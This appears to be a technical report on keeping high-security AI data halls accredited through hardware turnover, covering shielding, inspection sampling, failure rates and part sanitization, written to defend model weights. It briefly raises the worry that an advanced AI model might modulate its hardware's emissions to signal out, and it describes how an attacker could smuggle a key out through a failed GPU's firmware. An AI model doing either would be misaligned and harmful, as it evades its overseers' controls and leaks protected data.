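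Whether a refresh needs any of this depends mostly on power. Suppose a hall has 10 megawatts for 250 racks that draw 40 kilowatts each, and the operator wants to replace them with racks that draw 100 kilowatts each. The existing supply can run 100 of the new racks. If that is enough for the operator and the cooling system can handle them, nobody has to alter the walls. Filling all 250 positions would take 25 megawatts, so the operator would have to bring another 15 megawatts of electricity into the hall and carry the same amount of heat out.

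The cooling pipes would need large openings. Each liter of water absorbs about 42 kilojoules as it warms by 10°C, so removing 15 megawatts takes around 360 liters a second. At a flow speed of 2.5 meters a second, that requires a pipe about 43 centimeters (17 inches) across, plus another of the same size to carry the water back. ODNI's checklist includes a question about how the operator protects any air duct larger than 96 square inches, and each pipe would have more than twice that area inside. The checklist has no such question about water pipes, but an official would surely notice two this large.

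Operators can bring more cooling and power through the existing openings in the wall. If the new racks let the cooling water warm by 20°C instead of 10°C, the same flow through the same pipe carries away twice as much heat. Raising the voltage of a power feed can sometimes deliver more power through cables of a similar size. These changes would still require updated records, and the power filters that stop signals from leaking out along the cables might need replacing. But the changes would leave the wall intact, which makes it easier to argue that the refresh isn't a major modification.

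The operator could also do the building work first, as Livermore did before El Capitan arrived. The accrediting official would still have to approve the pipes and feeds, and might still insist on re-accreditation, but the new racks would then be only a change of equipment in a room that already had enough power and cooling for them. The operator would need a good estimate of what the next generation of racks will draw, because if it is too low, someone will have to cut into the wall again.

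## How often AI clusters change

Most GPUs seem to stay in their racks for much longer than the two or three years people often cite. A two- or three-year cycle would mean about two complete refreshes of an accredited hall between the accrediting official's five-yearly visits. A large cluster also changes in small ways every day, as parts fail and technicians reconnect cables, and the hall's records have to reflect those changes too.

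### How long GPUs last

Nvidia releases a major new architecture every 18 to 24 months, according to *The $176 Billion AI Accounting Trick*, an article by the broker INDmoney. The H100 shipped in 2022, Blackwell had overtaken it by 2024, and Rubin is arriving in 2026. Counting the upgraded versions in between, Nvidia releases a new product about once a year. Each release gives operators a reason to consider replacing their installed hardware, but doesn't require them to.

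Companies publish their own estimates of how long servers last, because their accounts spread the cost of a server over its expected life. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, took these figures from the latest annual reports:

| Company | Server life in the accounts | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None reported |
| Amazon | Six years, but five for some equipment | Cut that equipment from six to five in 2025 |
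| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five in 2023 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Raised most equipment to 5.5 in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None reported |

None of these companies reports GPUs separately from other servers, so the expected life of a GPU could be shorter than the table suggests.

Nobody seems to have measured how long a GPU stays in frontier training, the work of building the most advanced models. Two or three years is a plausible guess, because by then one or two newer architectures are on sale. Some GPUs probably stay longer. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs with HBM3, the memory in the H100. Meta was therefore probably still training large models on a 2022 design in 2025. GPUs that leave training can move to inference, which means running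 finished models. SiliconANGLE (2025) rejected a useful life of two to three years for this reason.

GPUs stay in use long after newer models surpass them. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip launched. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight years, and both clouds retired the K80 after about seven. These ages count from each model's launch, so the individual GPUs were probably a little younger. CoreWeave signed a contract in August that will keep some A100s, a 2020 design, running until 2029.

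Operators keep old GPUs because they are still profitable to rent out. Zeoli puts the rent for an A100 at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, and the cash cost of running one at about $0.40. An operator with spare power has little reason to remove an old GPU, but one that has run out of power might, because a newer chip does more work with the same electricity. The operator of an accredited hall with a fixed power supply and a frontier model to train could easily replace its racks sooner than a commercial cloud provider does.

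Rapid growth can also look like rapid replacement. Zeoli calculates that if a company's stock of GPUs grows by 50% a year, 61% of them will be two years old or less. Each GPU still stays for years, because most of the new racks go into new halls rather than replacing old ones.

### The dispute over depreciation

The investor Michael Burry, the best-known critic of these lifetimes, thinks companies actually replace this hardware every two to three years. He estimates that using those shorter lifetimes would cut the big cloud providers' reported earnings by more than $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, according to the National Law Review. Brightman, another critic, argues in Fortune (2026) that hardware's economic life ends once its revenue no longer covers the cost of buying, running and financing it.

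Falling rents and Amazon's accounts support the critics. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, but one-year contracts fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025. Besides shortening some lifetimes, Amazon recorded about $920 million in charges in late 2024 for equipment it had decided to retire early, which it attributed to the pace of AI development. The newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet takes this as an admission that six years was too long. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2025 that he didn't want to be stuck with years of depreciation on a single generation of hardware.

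Nvidia replies that its customers depreciate hardware over four to six years because that is how long they see it last. Rents have also recovered somewhat, with one-year H100 contracts back at $2.35 by March 2026. Meta lengthened its depreciation periods in the same month that Amazon shortened some of its own, and expected the change to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) sees nothing suspicious in the difference, since each company must estimate how long it will keep using its own equipment. Companies that overestimate also have to report a loss later, as Amazon did. Analysts at theCUBE Research expect the standard period to settle at about five years.

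Much of this argument doesn't matter to a security officer, because Burry could be right about profits even if the racks stay in place. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) points out that an old chip can still work and yet be a bad investment. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) observes that operators rarely dismantle or move a rack after installing it, and that the lenders to CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale restrict the sale of GPU servers. Amazon's early retirements are the best evidence of hardware leaving ahead of schedule, though they may have included many ordinary servers.

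Five or six years is therefore a sensible planning figure for most halls. Three years is a reasonable worst case for a hall that does frontier training and can't get more power.

### Rack power and building work

Each generation of racks has needed more power, nearly all of which turns into heat. These are approximate maximums for common Nvidia configurations:

| Generation | GPUs per rack | Power per rack | Power per GPU | Cooling |
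|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 32 | 26 kilowatts | 0.8 kilowatts | Air |
| H100 (2022) | 32 | 41 kilowatts | 1.3 kilowatts | Usually air |
| GB200 NVL72 (2024) | 72 | 120 kilowatts | 1.7 kilowatts | Mostly liquid |

In 2025 Nvidia announced plans for a rack of about 600 kilowatts, as much as 23 of the A100 racks.

An operator who avoids building work by installing fewer racks may still get a faster cluster. A 10-megawatt hall with 250 racks of H100s holds 8,000 GPUs. The same power can run 83 GB200 racks, which hold about 6,000 GPUs and would leave two-thirds of the rack positions empty. INDmoney's article puts Blackwell at roughly three times the training speed of the H100 at the same scale, so the smaller cluster would train more than twice as fast as the old one.

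The operator would have to install liquid cooling inside the hall, but the total heat would not increase. If chilled water already came into the hall to cool the air, the existing pipes through the wall might be enough.

### How often parts fail

Most published failure rates count interruptions to a training job, which are far more common than hardware replacements. Meta's Llama 3 run in 2024 had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Salpekar and colleagues found a rate of 2.3, about 40% lower, in Meta's newer job on 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory caused 23% of the interruptions, faulty GPU computation 7%, network switches and cables 5%, and solid-state drives 4%.

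At 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 29 a day, or one every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues give a higher rate for a cluster that size, one every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. The difference may arise because larger jobs stop for faults that smaller ones survive, or because the two figures measure different things.

Few of these faults lead staff to replace a GPU. The best replacement data comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) counted 14,821 critical errors on Delta's 448 A100s in 895 days, but staff replaced only four of the GPUs. Staff also replaced two of Delta's 608 H100s in 146 days, both because of memory faults. Resetting a GPU or restarting its server clears most errors.

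Those replacements amount to 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year. Only two H100s were replaced, so the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. Delta's GPUs were also busy only about half the time, and GPUs in a training cluster are used more heavily.

A bad batch of parts can make the failure rate much higher. Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, had 18,688 GPUs. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of automation, puts their average time to failure at about 2.8 years, a failure rate of roughly 30% a year. Replacements installed in 2017 lasted much longer, which suggests that the original parts had a defect.

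Whole servers fail more often than GPUs, since they have many other parts. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month on its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. New clusters fail more often. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily hardware failure rate started at 2% and fell to 0.1% after engineers dealt with the recurring problems.

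One failure can lead to several hardware changes. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs its machines, each of which has more than 100 replaceable parts. Monitoring software takes a faulty machine out of service, and tests then run for many hours. A diagnostic system picks the part most likely to be at fault, and a technician reseats it (takes it out and plugs it back in) or replaces it. The tests run again, and if the machine still fails, the technician tries something else. A technician might therefore replace two good parts before the bad one, and the hall's records should include all three swaps.

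Reseating fixes many faults without new hardware. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) reports that over ten months, reseating Meta's own network card solved the problem 63% of the time, compared with 39% for another vendor's card. By the end of that period, Meta's card was failing at a rate of 0.2 to 0.9 per 1,000 servers a month.

### Why the cabling changes

Repairs are the most frequent reason to touch a cable. *SHIFT* (2025) notes that the transceivers at the ends of optical links fail more often than copper cables, and Alibaba traced 6.7% of its training failures to optics. The fix can be as simple as cleaning the transceiver, according to *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025). But the proportions vary a lot between clusters. Optical cables caused only 0.9% of faults in the comparison data in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026).

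Estimates of how often links fail differ even more. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production data from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between network cards and switches failed each month, which implies that an average link would last about 146 years. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that assumes links last five years on average, a failure rate 29 times as high. Alibaba's measurement deserves more weight because the five-year figure only illustrates what happens at scale, but Alibaba may not have counted brief faults that cleared by themselves.

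A growing campus also needs new cables in its old halls. Salpekar and colleagues describe a Meta network that links every data center building directly to every other one and lets Meta add buildings over time. A fifth building therefore adds a new set of links to each of the first four, including any already accredited. An operator could avoid this by installing enough spare fiber between buildings at the start.

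Changes in network design can require more work inside the hall. In the "rail-optimized" networks now common in AI clusters, GPUs in the same position in different servers connect to the same switch. The cables to that switch are longer, so they have to be optical. An operator who adopts this layout in an older hall would have to replace most of the links between servers and switches.

An operator can move GPUs from training to serving customers without recabling if both jobs run on the same network. In a high-security hall, the jobs often wouldn't share a network, because a system that answers outside requests needs a connection that a training system shouldn't have. The operator would then have to move cables or rely on software to keep the two systems apart.

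### Optical circuit switches

Some operators can now rearrange a network without moving cables, by using optical circuit switches. An ordinary switch converts incoming light into electrical signals, reads each data packet's destination, and sends the packet on. An optical circuit switch steers light from one fiber straight into another without reading the packets, typically using tiny movable mirrors. Moving the mirrors changes which machines are directly connected.

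Google uses such switches at large scale with its TPU v4 chips, according to *SHORTCUT* (2025). *PCCL* (2025) reports that Google has also replaced the ordinary switches in the top layer of its data center network with them. The switches in the TPU v4 network can arrange the chips in different three-dimensional grids, which stay fixed during training, according to *ACOS* (2026). Operators usually change the connections before a job starts or between its phases. Researchers want to change them much more often, and one prototype can switch in seven microseconds.

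One method of choosing the connections gave about 20% more throughput on traffic recorded at Facebook than a fixed network of the same cost, according to *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026). But changing connections can disrupt running jobs, so *FastReChain* (2025) evaluates such methods partly by how many of the circuits in use they have to move.

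In a hall with optical circuit switches, the diagram of signal lines that ODNI requires would correctly show where each fiber runs but not which machines are connected. Nobody could draw every possible set of connections, because a switch with 128 inputs and 128 outputs has about 4 × 10²¹⁵ possible settings.

An operator could keep the diagram for the fibers and let the switch record its settings in a log. The log might be more reliable than a drawing that a technician has to remember to update, but it would depend on the software that controls the mirrors. An attacker who took over that software could connect two machines that should never be connected, and a person inspecting the hall would see nothing out of place. The switch couldn't filter the traffic either, because it doesn't process the data passing through it.

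The simplest safeguard is to keep fibers from networks with different levels of protection on separate switches, so that no mirror setting could connect them. The switches could then make a secure hall easier to run, because an operator could connect a spare rack in place of a failed one without sending anyone in to move cables.

### A typical week in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs

The published rates give a rough idea of how much a mature cluster changes in an average week. The estimate assumes a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each with one network card and one link out of the rack. For the failure rates, most of which come from eight-GPU servers, it assumes 12,500 servers of that size. For whole racks, it assumes 72 GPUs per rack, or 1,389 racks.

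| Change | Further assumptions | Number per week |
|---|---|---|
| GPU swaps | The two yearly rates from Cui and colleagues, 0.36% and 0.82% | 7 to 16 |
| Network card swaps | Failure rate from *From ASIC to Fleet* applies to each card; reseating fixes 63% | 2 to 8 |
| Server part swaps of all kinds, including the two rows above | IBM's 2% to 5% a month applies to servers, and each failure needs one new part | 58 to 144 |
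| Link repairs | Alibaba's rate applies to 100,000 links, or to 300,000 if the network has three layers of switches | 13 to 39 |
| Whole-rack replacements | Racks last three to eight years | 3 to 9 |
| Cables reconnected during those replacements | 72 per rack | 240 to 640 |

GPU memory has no row of its own because it is in the same package as the GPU, and technicians replace the two together.

Part swaps and link repairs add up to roughly 70 to 180 a week, or 10 to 26 a day. A single hall with 300 racks would have about two to six a day. The number of swaps could well be lower, since reseating fixes many failures. Link repairs could be much more common. If links lasted five years on average, the 100,000 links between servers and switches would produce about 385 failures a week instead of 13.

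Replacing racks requires far more cable work than repairs, even with the longest rack life in the table. Growth could add more. A cluster that grew by 50% a year would at first gain about 13 racks and more than 900 new cables a week, although a full hall has no room for more racks.

The work also arrives unevenly, which the weekly averages don't show. An operator would normally replace a few hundred racks within weeks or months and then leave them alone for years, so in most weeks there would be no whole-rack changes. Failures come in bursts too. If 2% of servers failed each day, as in the early days of the BlueLM cluster, 12,500 new servers would produce 250 failures a day. A hall's records are therefore most likely to fall behind in the first months after new hardware arrives.

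## Inspecting, testing and clearing equipment at cluster scale

A hall's security staff and record keepers are busiest in the months after a delivery. Security staff have to check new equipment for tampering before it is installed. While it runs, they need to know that the room's shielding still works and that nobody has hidden a transmitter among the racks. When a part fails, they have to decide whether it can leave the hall. Some of the rules for this work become very expensive to follow with 100,000 GPUs.

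### What an incoming inspection can find

An inspector wants to know whether a part is genuine and whether anyone changed it on the way. The cheapest check is to compare the serial numbers, seals and shipping records with the order. Other checks take longer, and all of them have blind spots:

| Check | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and seals | Wrong models, broken seals, gaps in the shipping record | Anything an attacker did before the seal went on |
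| Visual comparison with a trusted unit | Components that someone added or replaced on the surface | Anything under a heat sink or inside a chip's package |
| X-ray | Extra parts inside a package or circuit board | Changes to a chip's circuits, which are far too small to see, and anything behind thick copper |
| Electrical tests | Many counterfeits, unusual power use | A device that stays dormant during the test |
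| Firmware check | Altered or outdated firmware | Hidden hardware |

Most of these checks need a trusted unit of the same model for comparison, because an X-ray of a board with thousands of parts is hard to interpret on its own. If the attacker got into the factory, the trusted unit may have the same flaw. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who modifies a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. Incoming inspection is better at catching tampering between the factory and the data hall than tampering at the factory.

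There seems to be no published figure for the time or cost of inspecting one GPU. Checking a serial number might take a minute, but taking apart a liquid-cooled tray, X-raying it and reassembling it could take hours and might damage the tray.

The Department of Energy's *Equipment Inspection Request Worksheet* is a rare public example of how an agency reviews equipment for a secure area. The requester gives the equipment's make, model, serial number, location and classification level, and ticks boxes for features such as wireless links, cameras, microphones and storage. The request should also include the manual and explain how staff will configure the equipment. A security officer signs the request, then a technician inspects the equipment and makes a recommendation, a reviewer assesses it, and a designated federal official decides. The form sets no deadline for any of these steps.

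Identical items can share a form, which would help with a delivery of 300 racks. But the items must have no modifications or special-order features, and large AI companies often order hardware to their own specifications. The form also lists every serial number, so a GPU swap would make it out of date even when the swap leaves a SCIF's TEMPEST checklist accurate.

The approval holds only for the configuration and location on the form. The Department of Energy warns that a change to either may require a new review, and tells staff to consult their security officer first. The location is a room, so moving a rack within a data hall probably wouldn't matter, but moving it to the next hall would. Recabling might count as a new configuration, because the form calls for drawings of any system with several components. Some approvals also cover only one use or a limited period, so an operator could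 need a new approval even if nothing changes.

### How many units to inspect

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues asks companies to test a sample of new accelerators to confirm that the server can't read their protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that they reject unsigned firmware. A small sample is enough because all units of an accelerator model have the same design. If 20 units reject unsigned firmware, the rest very probably do too.

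A small sample is much less useful against tampering, because an attacker may have altered only a few units. To detect tampering, the draft requires physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-ray, material analysis and electrical testing. It doesn't specify which hardware is critical, how often to repeat the inspection, or whether inspecting a sample is enough.

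Suppose a delivery contains *N* units, an attacker has altered *D* of them, and an inspector picks *n* at random. The chance that the inspector picks none of the altered units is about (1 − *n/N*)^*D*. For a 95% chance of picking at least one, the inspector needs a sample of about *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*D*)). An inspector may also examine an altered unit and miss the alteration. The last column gives the sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one alteration if this happens half the time.

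| Altered units out of 100,000 | Sample if inspection never misses | Sample if inspection misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | About 300 | About 600 |
| 100 | About 2,950 | About 5,900 |
| 10 | About 26,000 | About 52,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 | Impossible |

With a single altered unit and an inspection that misses half, even checking all 100,000 would find it only 50% of the time.

Checking a sample of 300 units takes little work and can catch a supplier who mixes in counterfeits by the thousand, but it is almost useless against a targeted attack. Someone who wants to steal model weights may need to alter only one unit, and a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it.

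Inspecting larger samples soon becomes slow. If each inspection takes half an hour, 20 inspectors who each work 2,000 hours a year could check 300 units in a day, 26,000 in about four months and 95,000 in about 14 months. The operator could switch on each unit as soon as it passed, but the last of the 95,000 would lose nearly half of a 30-month life.

Inspecting every unit periodically would be harder still. Checking 100,000 units once a year means checking about 270 a day, and staff would have to pull each one out of a working rack, which would probably cause more faults than the inspections would find alterations.

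An operator can improve on a plain random sample by inspecting every unit of the most security-critical parts. The encryption devices on outside links and the devices that limit how fast data leaves a weight enclave are few enough to check one by one, and an attacker would gain a lot from altering them. For the GPUs, the operator could run quick automatic checks on every unit, including attestation where the chips support it, and X-ray only a sample. The operator should choose that sample after delivery, so that a dishonest supplier can't arrange for it to contain only clean units.

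Random placement can help too. Suppose an attacker has altered ten of 100,000 network cards, and 1,000 of the positions are especially sensitive. If staff assign the cards at random, there is about a 10% chance that at least one altered card ends up in a sensitive position. This works less well for GPUs, because almost every GPU in a training job holds part of the model.

The NIST control behind the draft's inspection requirement also lists signs that should prompt an inspection, such as a change in packaging, specifications, factory or seller. Checking for those signs takes little effort and directs inspectors to the deliveries where tampering is most likely.

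Replacement parts need the same checks as the original equipment, but an operator could do these in advance by inspecting a year's spares when they arrive and locking them in an accredited storeroom. A technician could then replace a failed part at night without calling an inspector.

### Two shielding standards

When the TEMPEST specialist orders radio shielding for a SCIF, the usual design under ICD 705 is a layer of foil between two sheets of wallboard, with the foil extending a few inches along the floor and ceiling. The foil weakens signals but doesn't enclose the room. According to *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article in the electrical engineering trade magazine In Compliance, the screws that hold the second sheet puncture the foil, and most pipes and ducts pass through it untreated.

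NSA 94-106, the specification that the SL5 draft cites for shielded racks, requires an enclosure shielded on all six sides, with special doors, filters on the power lines and treated openings for pipes and ducts. The enclosure must also meet set levels of attenuation, or signal reduction, of up to 100 decibels.

In Compliance warns that many projects cite ICD 705 and NSA 94-106 as if they were interchangeable. The ICD 705 documents neither mention NSA 94-106 nor set any level of attenuation. A foil named in the Tech Spec can't provide 100 decibels of attenuation above 1.5 gigahertz, according to its manufacturer's data. An operator who promised 100 decibels and built an ordinary SCIF wall would have to start again.

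Without a required shielding level, a re-test years later has nothing to compare its result with, and the hall could leak far more than it did at first without breaking any published rule. An operator should measure the shielding when the hall opens, even if no official asks for it, and keep the results for comparison.

An operator who follows the SL5 draft would put shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106 inside a room built to SCIF rules. Thiergart and colleagues want the racks partly as a second layer in case the room's shielding fails. They also worry that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send out messages.

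### Testing a hall and its racks

To test a shield, someone puts a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, then compares the reading with one taken without the shield. The difference is the attenuation in decibels. Every 10 decibels of attenuation cuts the power that gets through by a factor of ten.

NSA 94-106, *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), requires 13 measurements at different frequencies and field types. Testers must cover at least every 180 square feet of the surface, and go around every door frame, duct and filter. The worst reading counts as the result for the whole enclosure, so a single bad seam can cause a hall to fail the test.

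A hall that is 200 feet long, 100 feet wide and 20 feet high has 52,000 square feet of walls, floor and ceiling. Testing them takes nearly 3,800 measurements at 289 locations, not counting the doors and openings. 300 shielded racks would need at least 15,600 measurements, because testers must check at least four locations on any enclosure.

NSA wrote the method for rooms, though. The agency prefers the transmitter to be inside, but a rack full of trays has no space for an antenna. For the highest frequencies, the transmitter should be at least six meters from the shield where practical, but rows of racks would rarely leave that much room.

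If the enclosures don't need assembly on site, the contractor may be able to test one sample at its own plant, as long as it matches the others in everything that affects attenuation. That could replace 300 tests with one, but it wouldn't reveal a badly fitted door on a particular rack.

The US military's current rules are stricter about this. *TEMPEST Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026), a guide from the Navy's construction command, NAVFAC, covers enclosures under 50 square meters. It requires tests on the units the contractor delivers, unless the contract allows a test of the design alone. An independent laboratory or consultant must do the acceptance tests.

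A hall's shielding is best tested before anything is installed. *Standard Test Method for Electromagnetic Shielding Effectiveness*, an industry standard for relocatable enclosures, is meant for new enclosures without equipment or racks. An AI hall is new and empty only once. After servers are running, their radio noise can drown out the test signal if the receiver is inside. Putting the transmitter inside instead makes the noise matter less, but testers then have to aim strong radio signals past running machines.

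The operator might therefore have to shut down part of the hall for a full re-test. If $1 billion of hardware has a 30-month life, each day it all sits idle costs about $1.1 million. Re-testing during a refresh would make sense, when the old racks are out and the new ones aren't in yet.

Staff can do a quicker check in the meantime. Naval Facilities Engineering Command's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (1988) describes a handheld "sniffer" that detects magnetic fields leaking through a seam. It helps staff find leaks that they often can't see, but it doesn't measure attenuation, so they can't use it to prove that a hall meets a standard.

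### Doors, water and screws

Doors are usually the weakest part of a shield. A shielded door seals against its frame with rows of springy metal fingers or a metal mesh gasket, and it leaks wherever the contact is poor.

Axford (1982), in *Study of EMI/RFI Seals on Shielded-Enclosure Personnel Access Doors*, tested three such doors for the US Army. Each was supposed to provide 80 decibels of shielding. When new, only one did so at every point on the seal, and only at one of the two frequencies tested. After four months without maintenance, during which people opened the doors once or twice a week, shielding had fallen by 10 decibels or more at most points. In open air, a loss of 10 decibels lets someone pick up the same signal from about three times as far away.

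The main causes were a residue on the metal fingers and flattened mesh gaskets, not heavy use. Cleaning and lubricating the fingers brought those two doors back above 80 decibels, but Axford expected mesh gaskets to need replacing at least once a year.

The results are over 40 years old and cover only three doors. Modern seals may well last longer, but they still need regular attention. NAVFAC requires contractors to supply two years of cleaning kits and repair parts for the doors, along with two spare gaskets for every one installed. Armag's *Proving Performance* calls doors the most common failure point and recommends scheduled re-testing, though Armag sells SCIFs and has a commercial interest in saying so.

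This is a serious argument against shielding every rack in an AI hall. If 300 rack doors need cleaning every four months, staff have to clean 900 a year, or two or three a day. Keeping the doors shut wouldn't avoid this, because seals deteriorate even with little use. The maintenance that Axford tested dependably improved shielding only up to 80 decibels, while the SL5 draft requires 100, which would leak one-hundredth as much power. If the Task Force settles on a lower figure, the racks will be much easier to maintain.

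Water damages the seals too. All three of Axford's doors shielded less well when wet, and the mesh gaskets still performed poorly after drying because a white residue had formed on them. In Army use, the doors were exposed to rain and wet boots, but a leak in a liquid-cooled rack could also reach its door seal. Staff who repair such a leak should check the seal as well as the electronics.

Ordinary building work also causes damage. Someone may paint over the metal fingers, run a new cable without a filter, or put a screw through the shield to hang a sign. The Naval Facilities Engineering Command therefore prohibits screws, nails and bolts through shielding, but an electrician who has worked only in commercial data centers may not know about this rule.

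NSA requires an enclosure to keep its attenuation for at least five years with routine maintenance, but it doesn't set an interval for re-testing. A sensible operator might clean and check the doors every few months, test around any new opening before using it, and plan a full re-test about every five years, which would fit the accrediting official's visits.

### Searching for hidden devices

TSCM searchers typically measure the radio signals in the room and try to explain each one, look for unexpected heat, trace cables, and open up walls and furniture. They may also sweep surfaces with a detector that responds to electronic components even when switched off.

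These methods work best in a cool, quiet room with few electronics. In a running AI hall, the detector would respond to every server. A small transmitter might add less than a watt to a rack's 100 kilowatts of heat. Its signal could also be hard to pick out from the noise of thousands of processors, especially if it transmitted only briefly. Searchers could open the racks, but searching 300 racks this way could take weeks.

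It is unclear whether a TSCM team has ever searched a hall full of running AI servers. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's checklist records whether a team has inspected the SCIF, who did it and when, and whether anyone corrected the deficiencies, but not what the team searched. The entries for two halls could be identical even if one team opened every rack and the other looked only at the walls.

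A better plan is to search the hall while it is empty, then search each rack in a side room before it goes in. The operator has to inspect new equipment anyway, so the two jobs could share staff and tools. In a SCIF, however, only a government team could do the TSCM part. After that, security depends mostly on controlling what people bring into the hall.

Good shielding also makes the search easier. A transmitter's signal can only get out of a shielded hall through a door, a cable or a leak, so the team can listen at those places from outside, where the servers' radio noise is much weaker. The operator could install permanent receivers there and investigate any signal that wasn't present the month before.

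### What happens to failed parts

Volatile memory loses its contents without power. Non-volatile memory keeps them. A failed GPU tray usually has both kinds, and an operator who wants to send it out has to deal with each one:

| Part | Type of memory | What it could hold | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Volatile | Model weights and the data in use | Cut the power, wait, and record the time |
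| Firmware and settings chips | Non-volatile | Keys or small amounts of data | Remove and destroy |
| Server's management processor | Its storage is non-volatile | Passwords, logs and network addresses | Remove and destroy the storage |
| Solid-state drive | Non-volatile | A complete copy of the model | Destroy |

The treatments in the table follow the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's rule for office equipment that no longer works, which requires staff to erase the volatile memory, then remove the non-volatile memory and disks for destruction. The center's examples are copiers and classified fax machines, and an official might treat servers differently. Separate intelligence-community rules cover storage media that enter or leave a SCIF, and NSA has a detailed manual on sanitizing and destroying storage devices.

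GPU memory is the easier kind to clear, even though it holds the most valuable data. A broken GPU may not respond to an erase command, but unplugging it has nearly the same effect. Memory chips can keep some data for seconds or minutes without power, and longer when very cold, so staff should let the part sit before it leaves the room.

The firmware chips are a smaller risk but cause more trouble. A 64-megabyte chip could hold less than a hundredth of a percent of a one-terabyte model, so a thief would need more than 15,000 chips to carry out the whole model. But an encryption key needs only 32 bytes, so an attacker who got malicious code onto a GPU could write a key into its firmware chip, make the GPU fail, and wait for someone to mail the GPU to a repair center.

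If staff remove the firmware chip, though, the vendor gets back a board that won't start. The vendor probably can't test or repair it, and may refuse to replace it under warranty. The operator might persuade the official to let staff overwrite the chip and check the result instead, but that work is difficult on a broken board.

A simpler option is to agree in the purchase contract that the operator keeps failed parts. Server vendors already sell plans that let customers keep failed drives, and similar plans could cover GPUs. The operator would pay more and lose any resale value, and the vendor would lose the chance to examine the fault. A large buyer could offer to let the vendor's engineers examine failed parts in the data hall.

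Those engineers would have to follow the SCIF's rules. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wants maintenance staff with the right clearances where possible, and cleared escorts for everyone else. Computerized diagnostic equipment must stay under control inside the SCIF, and staff must prevent classified data from moving onto it. An engineer therefore couldn't connect a laptop to a faulty rack and then take the laptop home.

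A repair bench inside the accredited space would avoid many of these problems. A good part that a technician removes while looking for the bad one could go back on the shelf without sanitization.

Retiring a whole hall would be a much larger job. If removing the non-volatile chips took ten minutes per GPU, clearing the 21,600 GPUs in a 300-rack hall would take 3,600 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person. Shredding complete boards would be faster.

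Emergency plans for SCIFs must also cover destruction. Staff could not shred 300 racks in an hour, but if every drive is encrypted, they could erase the keys and cut the power. The operator would need to set up encryption before storing any sensitive data on the drives.

The operator can't erase the permanent identity key that a GPU uses for attestation, and a thief could extract it from a discarded GPU. Staff should therefore remove a GPU's identity from the list of trusted chips before the GPU leaves the data center.

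Replacement parts also need attention, because vendors often send refurbished ones under warranty, and more people have handled a refurbished GPU than a new one. Operators can ask for new parts in the contract. If a vendor repairs a part and returns it, the NIST control calls for inspecting it again because it has been out of the operator's custody.

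## What it costs each year to keep a facility accredited

Failed and retired parts that can't leave the building intact may cost an accredited AI site more than its guards do. An operator pays for guards and security officers whether or not the hardware changes. Alarm tests, shielding upkeep and background checks cost more as the site adds halls or staff. Hardware turnover adds only the costs that rise with each change, such as escorting installers and destroying old parts.

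### What governments spend on security

Government figures cover whole laboratories or agencies, so they are useful mainly as a check on estimates for one site. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Laboratory Tables*, Livermore received $100.6 million, or 3.8% of its funding from the department, in fiscal year 2026 from the account that pays for guards, alarms and other physical security. Los Alamos received $156.3 million, or 3.1%. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which does mostly unclassified research, received $8.0 million, or 0.8%, even though computing research is one of its largest programs.

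The two weapons laboratories have thousands of staff and many sensitive buildings, so an AI site should need much less than $100 million a year for the same services. But the price is rising. The Department of Energy (2025) had about $1.08 billion for security at all its nuclear weapons sites in fiscal year 2025 and requested 15% more for 2026.

The only government-wide estimates are old. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) collected agencies' estimates of what it cost to protect classified information, which totaled $18.39 billion for fiscal year 2017. Physical security accounted for $2.63 billion (14%) of that, and protecting classified computer systems for $6.59 billion. TSCM searches and operations security (keeping unclassified details from revealing secrets) together cost $238 million, just over 1%. Contractors spent another $1.49 billion.

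ISOO warned that nobody could audit or reconstruct the agencies' figures, so they are only a rough guide, even for 2017. Based on those figures, walls and guards seem to have been a fairly small part of the total cost.

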